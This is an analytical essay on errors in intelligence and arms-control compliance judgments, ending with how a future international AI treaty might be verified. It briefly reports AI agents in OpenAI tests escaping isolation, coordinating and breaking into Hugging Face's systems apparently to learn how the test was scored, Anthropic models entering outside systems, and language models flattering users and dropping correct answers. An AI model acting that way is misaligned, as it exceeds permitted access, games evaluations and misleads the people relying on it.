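The most famous red team in American intelligence reviewed estimates of Soviet strategic forces in 1976. Critics had accused the CIA of being too relaxed about Soviet power, with some reason, because estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly predicted fewer long-range missiles than the Soviets built. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders, proposed that independent experts examine the same secret evidence. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

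Of the three panels, the two on Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy dealt with fairly technical questions and attracted less controversy. The name "Team B" usually refers to the third, on Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led this panel and helped recruit the panel's members, whom the CIA approved. The panel acknowledged in its report that its members had been selected because they took a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

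Team B accused the agencies of mirror imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders, like American ones, thought nobody could win a nuclear war and wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack. Team B believed Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war. It also complained that analysts counted weapons and paid too little attention to what Soviet officers wrote about using them.

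Some of Team B's specific claims were badly wrong. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. It also considered whether the Soviets could detect American submarines without relying on sound. It found no evidence of a working system, but thought this absence was hard to understand and suggested that such a system might already be in service. Team B treated the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment, a mistake analysts later made over Iraq.

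Pipes maintained that critics had missed the point, since his panel's job was to explain Soviet aims, not to count bombers. Documents that emerged after the Cold War confirmed his claim that Soviet commanders planned in detail for fighting with nuclear weapons. But armies also plan for wars that their governments hope to avoid. Former Soviet officers and officials interviewed for the Pentagon in the early 1990s described leaders who feared nuclear war and doubted that anyone could win it. Defenders can also say that Team B did something useful by forcing the agencies to state their assumptions, even if Team B's own assumptions were worse.

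The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that the panel's membership had largely determined its conclusions. Selecting people who disagree with the consensus is reasonable, and Nemeth's work suggests that their sincerity made the challenge more effective. But a panel of only pessimists was unlikely to report that the agencies were already too pessimistic. A later CIA review found that estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernize their strategic forces. A second panel, of people who thought the CIA too alarmist, would have tested whether the estimate was too pessimistic.

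### The Syrian reactor

In spring 2007, Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. They seemed to show a nuclear reactor similar to one in North Korea. American satellites had already photographed the building, but analysts had not established its purpose. After the error over Iraq's weapons, the Bush administration did not want to accuse another Arab government on weak evidence.

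Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015), based partly on interviews with officials, describes two checks on the conclusion that the building was a nuclear reactor. In the first, an outside expert on nuclear programs received the images without being told where the building was. He recognized a North Korean reactor. In the second, a group had to assume that the building was not a reactor and explain what else it could be. The best alternative it found was a fake reactor.

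Israel bombed the building that September. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the ruins and put up a new building. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

These checks were better designed than Team B. The question was narrow, and the evidence included photographs of the reactor's parts. The outside expert could not rely on his opinion of Syria because he did not know the photographs came from there. The second group argued for an innocent explanation, but was free to report that it had not found a good one. If Team B's members had failed to find evidence of Soviet superiority, they could still have said that the Soviets were hiding it.

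Even with these checks, American agencies had low confidence that the building at Al Kibar was part of a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead. They had high confidence that it was a reactor, which was enough to show that Syria had broken its duty to declare the site. But President Bush thought he could not justify an attack without more confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program, and he declined Israel's request to bomb it. A red team's success on one question should not make officials more confident about another.

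The success also came after another country had obtained the decisive photographs. Once someone suspected that the building was a reactor, a red team could test that suspicion, but the red team reviews did not discover the reactor.

### Which remedy suits which error

An agency can most easily reduce the risk of a false accusation once it has a suspect and a file of evidence. It can remove the country's name and show the file to outside experts, as it did with the Syrian photographs. It can also ask a separate group to develop the best innocent explanation and say what evidence would distinguish it from a violation. Such a group might have asked to see the Italian rocket's specifications, or to examine yellow rain under a microscope. These reviews would do little to detect a violation that nobody suspected.

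To find such a violation, an agency needs a red team that plays the cheating government. For example, engineers given Iraq's budget, electricity supply and import restrictions might well have suggested calutrons. The team should then tell collectors what to look for, such as large iron orders or an underground power cable.

Officials should not treat such a list as evidence that the country is cheating. People tend to give an event a higher total probability when they consider several detailed ways it could happen. In experiments that Mandel and colleagues cite, students separately estimated the chance of terrorism by al-Qaeda and by others. The two estimates added up to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole. A red team that describes six ways for B to hide nerve agent could therefore make a violation seem much more likely, even if no one has found evidence of one.

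ACH is a poor remedy for either error if analysts rely on its score. In the example of B's building, the score understated strong evidence of a violation, then pointed toward an accusation once the analyst added a hypothesis about concealment. A matrix can still help reviewers catch both kinds of error if it shows how informative each item of evidence is and which items come from the same source.

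## Machine-learning tools and automation bias

After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Admiral Jeremiah found that American agencies were collecting far more pictures than they could examine. Agencies now leave much of this work to machine-learning software, which derives its rules from examples, such as thousands of labeled photographs. Some analysts also use language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write fluent answers to questions. These tools can find things that people would miss, but they also create a risk of automation bias, or relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

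### Current uses

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets satellite images for the American government. Its Maven system automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* reports that the agency puts a standard notice on every computer-made product that "has not been touched by human hands." Some products therefore seem to reach readers without an analyst's review.

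Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA was already using AI to translate documents and to alert analysts to important developments outside working hours. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, as saying that AI tools will "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with the agency's standards, though they "won't do the thinking." He also said the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. By September 2026 the agency was giving officers advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. Ellis did not say whether AI would help judge treaty compliance. But how key judgments are drafted matters, as the 2007 estimate on Iran showed, because many officials read little else in an estimate.

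Treaty inspectors mostly use machine learning to decide what a person should look at. The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites in 2021. The European Union's inspectors have similar footage to review, and the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) says a new tool can cut the number of events they must check by hand over six months from 700 to 11. The Centre developed the tool and says it still spots everything that matters, but gives no error rates. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the report of a January 2025 workshop, concluded that AI cannot replace inspectors or "recommend safeguards conclusions."

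### Five violations among 10,000 sites

Suppose A's detector scans satellite images of 10,000 industrial sites, five of which violate the treaty. It flags 90 percent of violations and 1 percent of innocent sites. A can expect it to flag four or five violations and about 100 innocent sites, so only about one flag in 23 is correct.

The label on each flag may greatly overstate the chance of a violation. Suppose the developers tested the detector on 1,000 images of violations and 1,000 of innocent sites, many of them simulated. It flagged 900 of the first group and 10 of the second, so about 99 percent of its flags were correct, and the software now prints "violation, 99%" beside each one. That figure was accurate for the test, in which half the images showed violations, but only about 4 percent of the flags among A's 10,000 sites are correct.

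An analyst with 104 flags to review in a week might copy the label into her summary. Her branch chief, who doesn't know how the developers calculated the label, might then write "almost certainly a violation." The minister might accuse B in public, even though nobody involved has lied or ignored the evidence.

A second check could prevent this. Suppose A takes soil samples at all 104 sites, and the soil test has the same error rates as the detector, but the two tests' errors are independent. About four violations and one innocent site would fail both tests, so a site that fails both is about 80 percent likely to be a violation. The soil test would also clear some real violations, raising the expected number of misses from about 0.5 to 1.

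An analyst who checks the flagged sites may defer to the tool's label. If she confirms 90 percent of the real violations among them but also half of the innocent sites, only about one in 13 of the sites she confirms will be a violation, though the minister will be told that a person has reviewed them all.

In seismic monitoring, human reviewers have caught software errors by using evidence that the software did not use. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, studied events that the test-ban network's software had assembled automatically from signals at different stations. Experts later rejected more than 58 percent of the events in the study's data. The software had used only data from the stations that detected something, while the experts also considered which other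 stations should have detected a real event but had not.

### Too much trust and too little

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use a machine's advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had supposedly finished testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

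People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after 20 percent of the AI's recommendations. The rate was 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closest to the right balance.

The switching rates alone don't establish this, because changing an answer was sometimes the right decision. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to rely on a system that has supposedly been tested extensively.

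Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, and hardly cared whether it was a machine. Their training may explain these results, but they took the survey in 2025 and the comparison group in 2022, so they had also had three more years to get used to AI.

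Kahn and colleagues found that distrust was far more common than overreliance, with both groups rejecting correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials. That figure may be much too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals of 1,592 and 516 trials are about what they would have got by counting every easy round with AI advice. If they did count every such round, many of the apparent rejections were participants keeping an answer that was already right.

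Trials with doctors give clearer evidence about language models. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. This group scored 73 percent on average, and the other group scored 85 percent. Training evidently did not protect the physicians completely. But the experiment compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show that physicians would do better without any.

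Goh and colleagues found the opposite problem in 2024. They randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use their usual reference sources either with or without the language model GPT-4. The median scores were 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had it must have ignored much of what it could offer, or not known how to ask for it.

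Automation bias could be weaker or stronger in compliance work than in these experiments. Analysts have weeks instead of seconds to decide, and colleagues who can object. But they seldom learn whether a judgment was right, so they can rarely tell when a tool is reliable. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about as often as it was right. A real tool would be wrong far less often, which could strengthen the bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

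The aircraft task also measured only how often people act on a false alarm, which could lead to a false accusation. Overreliance can also cause people not to look when no alarm has sounded, and the task could not measure how often this happens. A's analysts might stop making spot checks of the nearly 9,900 sites that the detector did not flag, and any violation at those sites would then be very hard to find.

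### Training data with few violations

A detector learns to recognize violations from examples, and treaty violations are rare. *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region* (2025) describes software trained to distinguish mining tremors, blasts and natural earthquakes in the Czech Republic. About 90 percent of the events were mining tremors. The best model was very accurate, but most of its errors were blasts or earthquakes that it classed as mining tremors. The usual remedies, such as giving rare events more weight, caught a few more of them but created so many false alarms that overall performance fell.

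Those researchers at least had real examples of each kind of event. Developers of a detector for secret uranium enrichment might have only a few, all sites that somebody eventually found. The software would then learn to recognize badly hidden plants, or plants that use familiar methods. A detector trained in 1990 on pictures of centrifuge plants would have had little chance of recognizing Iraq's calutrons. The labels may also be wrong. If developers had used American compliance findings from the 1980s to label their data, their software would have learned to treat yellow pollen on leaves as a sign of chemical warfare.

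Simulated examples can fill some of the gap, and participants in the IAEA workshop recommended trying them while checking how well they work in real conditions. But the simulations will reflect what the developers think a violation looks like. If the developers assume that every enrichment plant has air defenses, the detector will tend to miss plants without them.

Software can also learn what is normal and flag any change. NGA's director told The Cipher Brief that the agency's warning work looks for things "different from the baseline." This approach requires no examples of violations, but most changes are innocent, and a patient violator can make its preparations look normal. At India's test site, activity resembling test preparations had gone on for years before the 1998 nuclear tests, so the final preparations might not have stood out.

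Software can also learn to rate events as more likely where they have happened before. The test-ban network uses a program that draws on the locations of past earthquakes and explosions to help determine whether a set of signals came from a real event. Its designers had to allow some probability of an event everywhere else on Earth, since a government could conduct a secret test where nothing has been recorded.

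### Language models that agree with the user

Language models tend to give answers that match what the user already believes. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested five AI assistants and found that they often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. The researchers traced the problem partly to how developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, because people often prefer answers that match their own views.

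Those models are old, and current ones may behave much better, but the pressure to please users remains. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the model too flattering.

Suppose A's analyst tells a language model that B's building makes nerve agent and asks it to review her draft. The reply praises her reasoning and adds that the double fence and night deliveries fit her conclusion. She may treat this as a second opinion. But if the model would have been just as likely to agree had she written that the building makes pesticide, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her confidence in her conclusion.

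She can reduce the problem by giving the model the evidence without her conclusion and asking for the best case on each side. She could also remove B's name, as in the blind review of the Syrian photographs. An agency could test for the bias by giving the model the same evidence twice, with opposite conclusions attached.

### Several analysts with one model

Analysts who all copy the same model add no evidence to its answer, just as agencies that defer to the CIA add none to the CIA's view. Suppose there is an even chance that a site is in violation, and five analysts, each right 70 percent of the time, all conclude that it is. The probability of a violation rises to about 99 percent if they worked independently but only to 70 percent if they all copied an equally reliable model, though the minister sees five signatures in both cases.

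In a research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University warns that language models may lead analysts to favor the most common interpretation. She recommends using several models alongside human judgment and recording which parts of an assessment came from a machine. She reports no experiment, but such records would help reviewers tell whether two analysts had relied on the same output.

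Checking one model's answer against others catches fewer errors than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, well above chance. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An agency that consults three leading models may therefore get closer to one independent opinion than three. A soil sample or a human source is more likely than another model to reveal an error that the models share.

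### How the tools can reduce error

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people forecast events with the help of an AI assistant. Two of the assistants used an advanced model. The researchers instructed one to forecast well and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. People who used either one were roughly a quarter more accurate than those who used a weaker model that did not offer forecasts. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the assistants made people's forecasts too alike, so the risk of shared errors may depend on the task and on how heavily people rely on the model.

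Language models can also suggest possibilities that people overlook. In a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues at Google, 20 doctors listed up to ten possible diagnoses per case for 302 difficult published cases. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 36 percent of cases when they worked unaided, 44 percent when they used search engines and other standard sources, and 52 percent when they also had a language model designed for the purpose. Doctors can test each diagnosis on the list, much as an intelligence agency can look for evidence of each way to make nerve agent.

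## What evidence of cheating on an AI agreement would look like

As far as the public record shows, no binding agreement between states limited how far anyone could develop AI in late 2026, but several groups had called for one. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the U.S. government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had already drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would limit training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model from data, by banning those of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Scher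 and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers a milder rule. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a compute threshold in advance and let monitors follow it, but neither would have to stop. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses half of that capacity, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in 23 days.

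The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. This objection is weaker against Daley's rule than against a ban, because his rule sets no cap. But monitors would still have to count operations, and hospitals, advertisers and armies all use the same chips.

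### Satellite images and power use

American analysts looking for an undeclared Chinese training run might start with satellite images. A large data center has a wide, flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, and rows of cooling equipment and generators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a warehouse can have a similar footprint, though a building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably not a data center. Images are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding new sites or tracking what happens inside a finished one.

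Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. For xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, this method gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. A data center at the top of that range could hold two and a half times as many chips as one at the bottom. Even an exact figure would not show whether the chips were training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that monitors would struggle to distinguish these activities by their power use if a government were trying to deceive them.

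Images can also show that a company's claim is false when the company has broken no rule. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from that month showed that the builders had not finished the foundations. The Federation of American Scientists suspects that the developer was being optimistic or seeking publicity. If a Chinese company boasted of 100,000 chips but had installed 60,000, American analysts following Daley's rule would look for 40,000 chips that never existed.

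### Chip inventories

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Each country would register its AI chips, and inspectors would check a random sample and use cameras to detect removals. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track. But millions were already in use by 2024, and nobody had tracked them centrally.

Suppose China registers a million chips and secretly moves 5,000 of them. Inspectors who check 600 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If China has moved none, but its records are wrong about one chip in a thousand because of scrapped machines and typing errors, the inspectors still have a 45 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Knowing only that at least one chip is missing therefore roughly doubles the odds of a violation. The number missing is more informative,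 since the inspectors should expect about three if China has moved the chips and fewer than one if it hasn't. Finding exactly one missing should lower the odds of a violation by more than half, while finding four should raise them more than fiftyfold.

Those 5,000 chips alone would need about 15 months to reach the threshold. But several groups of that size could share a run, so Scher and Thiergart think monitors might have to watch even fairly small data centers. They doubt that searching for secret sites would be reliable, though it might work if a violation required more than 50,000 chips in one place.

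### Data-center records

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain how monitors could check the use of known chips. A data center declares the work it has done, and the monitors calculate how much chip time that work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

Unexplained chip-hours could have gone into a secret training run, or the operator could be inefficient. Suppose an honest Chinese data center runs 100,000 chips at 30 percent efficiency, but the monitors assume 50 percent, which Baker and colleagues say training runs commonly achieve. The declared work would then account for only 60 percent of the chip-hours. At 50 percent efficiency, the other 40 percent would be enough for an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

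If the monitors assumed 30 percent instead, they would clear this operator. But an operator that actually achieved 50 percent could then finish its declared work in 60 percent of the time and use the rest for a secret run, and the accounts would still balance. The assumed efficiency therefore works like a threshold for declaring a violation, and lowering it reduces false accusations but lets more cheating go undetected. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors assume an efficiency operators can achieve in practice and help inefficient operators reach it.

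Monitors could also repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. The results may differ even if the declaration was honest, because computers round numbers, so the order in which chips add them can change the answer. For finished models, Baker and colleagues think both sides could get identical results by agreeing on settings and using whole-number arithmetic.

They conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined opponents, so nobody knows how often it would catch a violation or raise a false alarm. The methods may also be less independent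 when they raise false alarms than when they detect violations, because an operator that keeps careless records could fail the chip count, the accounting and the repeated calculation for the same innocent reason.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Inspectors at a data center can count chips and look for hidden rooms, but Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors would still have to judge what the chips are for. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. The paper, which studies inspection rules in 33 arms control treaties, recommends that anomalies in computing activity trigger inspections automatically, because governments have often been unwilling to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron. Automatic inspections would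 catch some violations that would otherwise be missed, but they would also send inspectors to many data centers that are merely badly run.

An employee can reveal what a project is for. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. If 300 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is 95 percent. With 30 people it is 26 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, since a government can choose loyal employees and watch them all, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send many employees to private meetings with the monitors, so that attending one doesn't identify anyone as an informant.

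An honest whistleblower may still be wrong. An engineer who sees only part of a project might not know that her employer has declared it under another name. Rewards could also lead people to invent reports, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

National intelligence agencies can work without China's cooperation, and they have often alerted the IAEA to nuclear violations. But if they intercepted a company's order to keep a project out of the usual records, the company might be hiding either a forbidden training run or a product it wants to keep secret from competitors. The United States would also find it hard to show other governments its evidence without exposing its sources.

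### What counts as one training run

Even with complete records, the two governments could disagree about whether a run crossed the threshold. During training, chips often repeat calculations because that is faster than fetching stored results. A run might total 9 × 10²⁵ operations without the repeats and 1.1 × 10²⁶ with them. China could exclude the repeats and leave the run undeclared, while the United States could count them and accuse China of a violation.

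The line between training a model and running one is also unclear. Developers increasingly train new models on material written by existing ones. If a company spends 5 × 10²⁵ operations producing this material and 7 × 10²⁵ training on it, the total exceeds the threshold but the training alone does not. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without further training by doing more computation on each question. A rule about training would not cover that.

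Training runs can also build on each other. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second company buys it and trains it further with another 6 × 10²⁵. Neither company has crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but training the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶. The companies may have divided the work to avoid declaring it, or the second may have bought the model for ordinary commercial reasons. The treaty would have to specify whether to add the runs together, and which country must declare the total if the companies are in different ones.

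As training methods improve, a fixed threshold on computation becomes less effective at limiting what models can do. If efficiency doubles every year, then after three years a run just under the threshold will produce a model that would have taken eight times as much computation at the start. American analysts might then see a Chinese model far better than its declared computation seems to allow. They could suspect a secret run, but a new method would look the same from outside, and China would have commercial and military reasons not to explain it. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into such methods. That would address the gap, but monitors would then have to detect research, which leaves much less physical evidence than chips do.

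### Violations that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Agents are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during badly configured tests.

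These intrusions would not have broken Daley's rule, which covers only training. But when hundreds of programs cooperate in an attack from one company's computers, investigators would normally infer that people planned it, and these intrusions weaken that inference. METR could examine the agents' reasoning, but Chinese intelligence probably could not have. If agents in an American laboratory started a large undeclared training run, or tampered with the monitors' records, Beijing would see much the same evidence as if Washington had ordered it.

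Baker and colleagues suggest judging responsibility partly by who reports a violation. A government should notice a violation on its own territory before foreign monitors do, so its silence could indicate that it is involved. But the Hugging Face case shows that monitors would have to allow time for a party to discover its own role. The attack took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16. According to OpenAI's August report, the company did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, so its silence before then was not a sign of guilt.

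A government that had ordered a violation could blame its AI agents. The instructions people gave the agents, and what the government did after learning of the violation, would be better evidence of whether it was ordered than the violation itself. The government might stop the training run and hand over the records, or it might keep the resulting model. But those records may contain the laboratory's most valuable secrets.

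### Daley's argument about access

Daley argues that this conflict between evidence and secrecy can make itself worse. A government that fears espionage limits what monitors may see. The limits leave doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement in the other country use to demand more access, and those demands make the first government more afraid of espionage. Better analytical tools do not necessarily help, because software that detects a forbidden run may also reveal from the same data how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are.

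Some researchers are more hopeful. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Baker and colleagues describe secure computers that would examine a laboratory's code and data and tell monitors only whether the laboratory had passed. Daley acknowledges that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but doubts this proves such methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

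If the monitors saw only a "fail", they would also be unable to tell a rounding error from a secret run. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose asking for clarification, then investigating more closely, then temporarily seeing more than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, monitors could demand that a country switch off its data centers while they investigate. These steps are sensible, but those after the first expose more secrets or cost more money, so an honest country that often triggers false alarms would have good reason to resist them.

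Daley's cycle is plausible but not established, and governments have sometimes accepted close monitoring. Under the INF Treaty, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But those inspectors only needed to know whether a truck carried a banned missile, which they could learn at the gate without seeing how the factory worked.

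## Which errors AI compliance assessments would be most prone to

No government has yet judged whether another is keeping a binding agreement on AI, so any ranking of the likely errors has to be inferred from past arms control cases. The table lists what encouraged each error in those cases and whether an AI agreement would create the same condition, with the closest matches first.

| Rank | Error | What encouraged it before | Would an AI agreement share this? | Likely result |
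|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmation bias | Iraq's history of deceiving inspectors | Yes. With no record of violations, analysts would rely on their opinion of the other country | False accusations of rivals, missed violations by friends |
| 2 | Worst-case assumption | Fear of missing a threat, as with Team B and Iraq | Yes, if officials think a small lead could be decisive | False accusations |
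| 3 | Politicization | Leaders publicly committed to a disputed policy | Yes, and companies would add commercial interests | Whichever error suits the policy |
| 4 | Stovepiping | Officials who took raw reports past the analysts | Yes, if companies give secret evidence directly to officials | Mostly false accusations |
| 5 | Mirror imaging | Little knowledge of how foreign leaders or engineers saw their choices | Partly. American and Chinese companies use similar methods | Mostly missed violations |
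| 6 | Automation bias | Experiments show it, but no documented compliance case does | Probably, since monitors would need software to search huge records | Either |
| 7 | Overcorrection | Public blame after a failure | Not until the first failure | The opposite of the first error |
| 8 | Groupthink | A cohesive group, though the Iraq case for it is weak | Perhaps, if the few specialists all know one another | Either |

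AI compliance assessments would be most prone to confirmation bias, because analysts would have no past cases to check their expectations against. Two analysts who agree about a discrepancy at a Chinese data center could still disagree about whether China is cheating, and neither could show that the other's initial estimate of the likelihood of cheating was wrong.

Chip smuggling is weak evidence of whether Beijing would break an agreement it had negotiated, because smugglers break American export rules that China never accepted. But smuggling seems to be common, so an analyst might take a base rate from it.

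The next most likely error is assuming the worst, because each side fears falling behind. Baker and colleagues warn that a state that holds back while others don't could end up at a strategic disadvantage. If officials think a small lead could be decisive, analysts may report every unexplained hour of chip use as part of a secret training run.

Relying on AI companies for evidence raises the risk of politicization and stovepiping. The American government owned the satellites that photographed Iraq, but AI companies own many of the records that would reveal misuse of their models, and they compete with the Chinese companies they would be reporting on. Few analysts are likely to know both AI engineering and Chinese institutions well enough to challenge what the AI companies report. In the tubes dispute, the rocket analysts who supported the CIA didn't know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. Similarly,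 China specialists could easily lack facts that chip specialists know, and vice versa.

Mirror imaging ranks lower because American and Chinese developers mostly use similar chips and software, so projecting American practice onto China will often be right. When it is wrong, analysts could miss a great deal. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that the Chinese company Meituan says it trained one model entirely on its own specialized chips. Monitors who counted only American-designed chips would overlook such a project, much as analysts looking for centrifuges overlooked calutrons.

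Three recent disputes only partly test this ranking, because they concern export rules and companies' terms of use rather than a treaty, and because most of the government's analysis is secret.

### Banned chips

The United States bars exports of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China. In December 2025 the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using smuggled ones. The sources said smugglers had installed the chips in data centers abroad, let equipment companies inspect them, and then dismantled them and shipped them to China (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). Nvidia, which profits from chip sales, called the claims "far-fetched" (Alleyne, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*, 2025).

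On February 23, 2026, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which were probably in Inner Mongolia. According to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official would not say how the government knew, but said the government believed DeepSeek would remove the technical signs that it had used the chips. This made the claim hard to disprove, because finding no such signs would also be consistent with it. Analysts had likewise attributed the lack of evidence in Iraq to concealment.

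In November 2026 UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined the published weights of Chinese models, which apparently still held some signs of the chips used to train them. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Before training, software fills the model with random numbers, and the chip divides this work among its processors, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many processors the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the counts as 132 for Nvidia's older Hopper chips and 148 or 152 for Blackwells. Training leaves a few of the original numbers unchanged, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data.

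The researchers found Blackwell patterns in six models from four Chinese companies. For one DeepSeek model, they ran the procedure on a Blackwell chip and exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A Hopper chip produced no such matches. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. These models served as controls, which the Minnesota chemists never adequately reported for yellow rain. The researchers ruled out a specially configured chip from AMD, another American company, as the source of the pattern in one model and thought it very unlikely for the other five.

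This is good evidence that the companies had access to Blackwells, though no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November. It does not show that they smuggled any. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers as saying that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located." Chinese companies can apparently rent Blackwells abroad legally, and a rented chip would leave the same pattern as a smuggled one. A company could also have created the starting numbers on a Blackwell and trained the model on a different chip.

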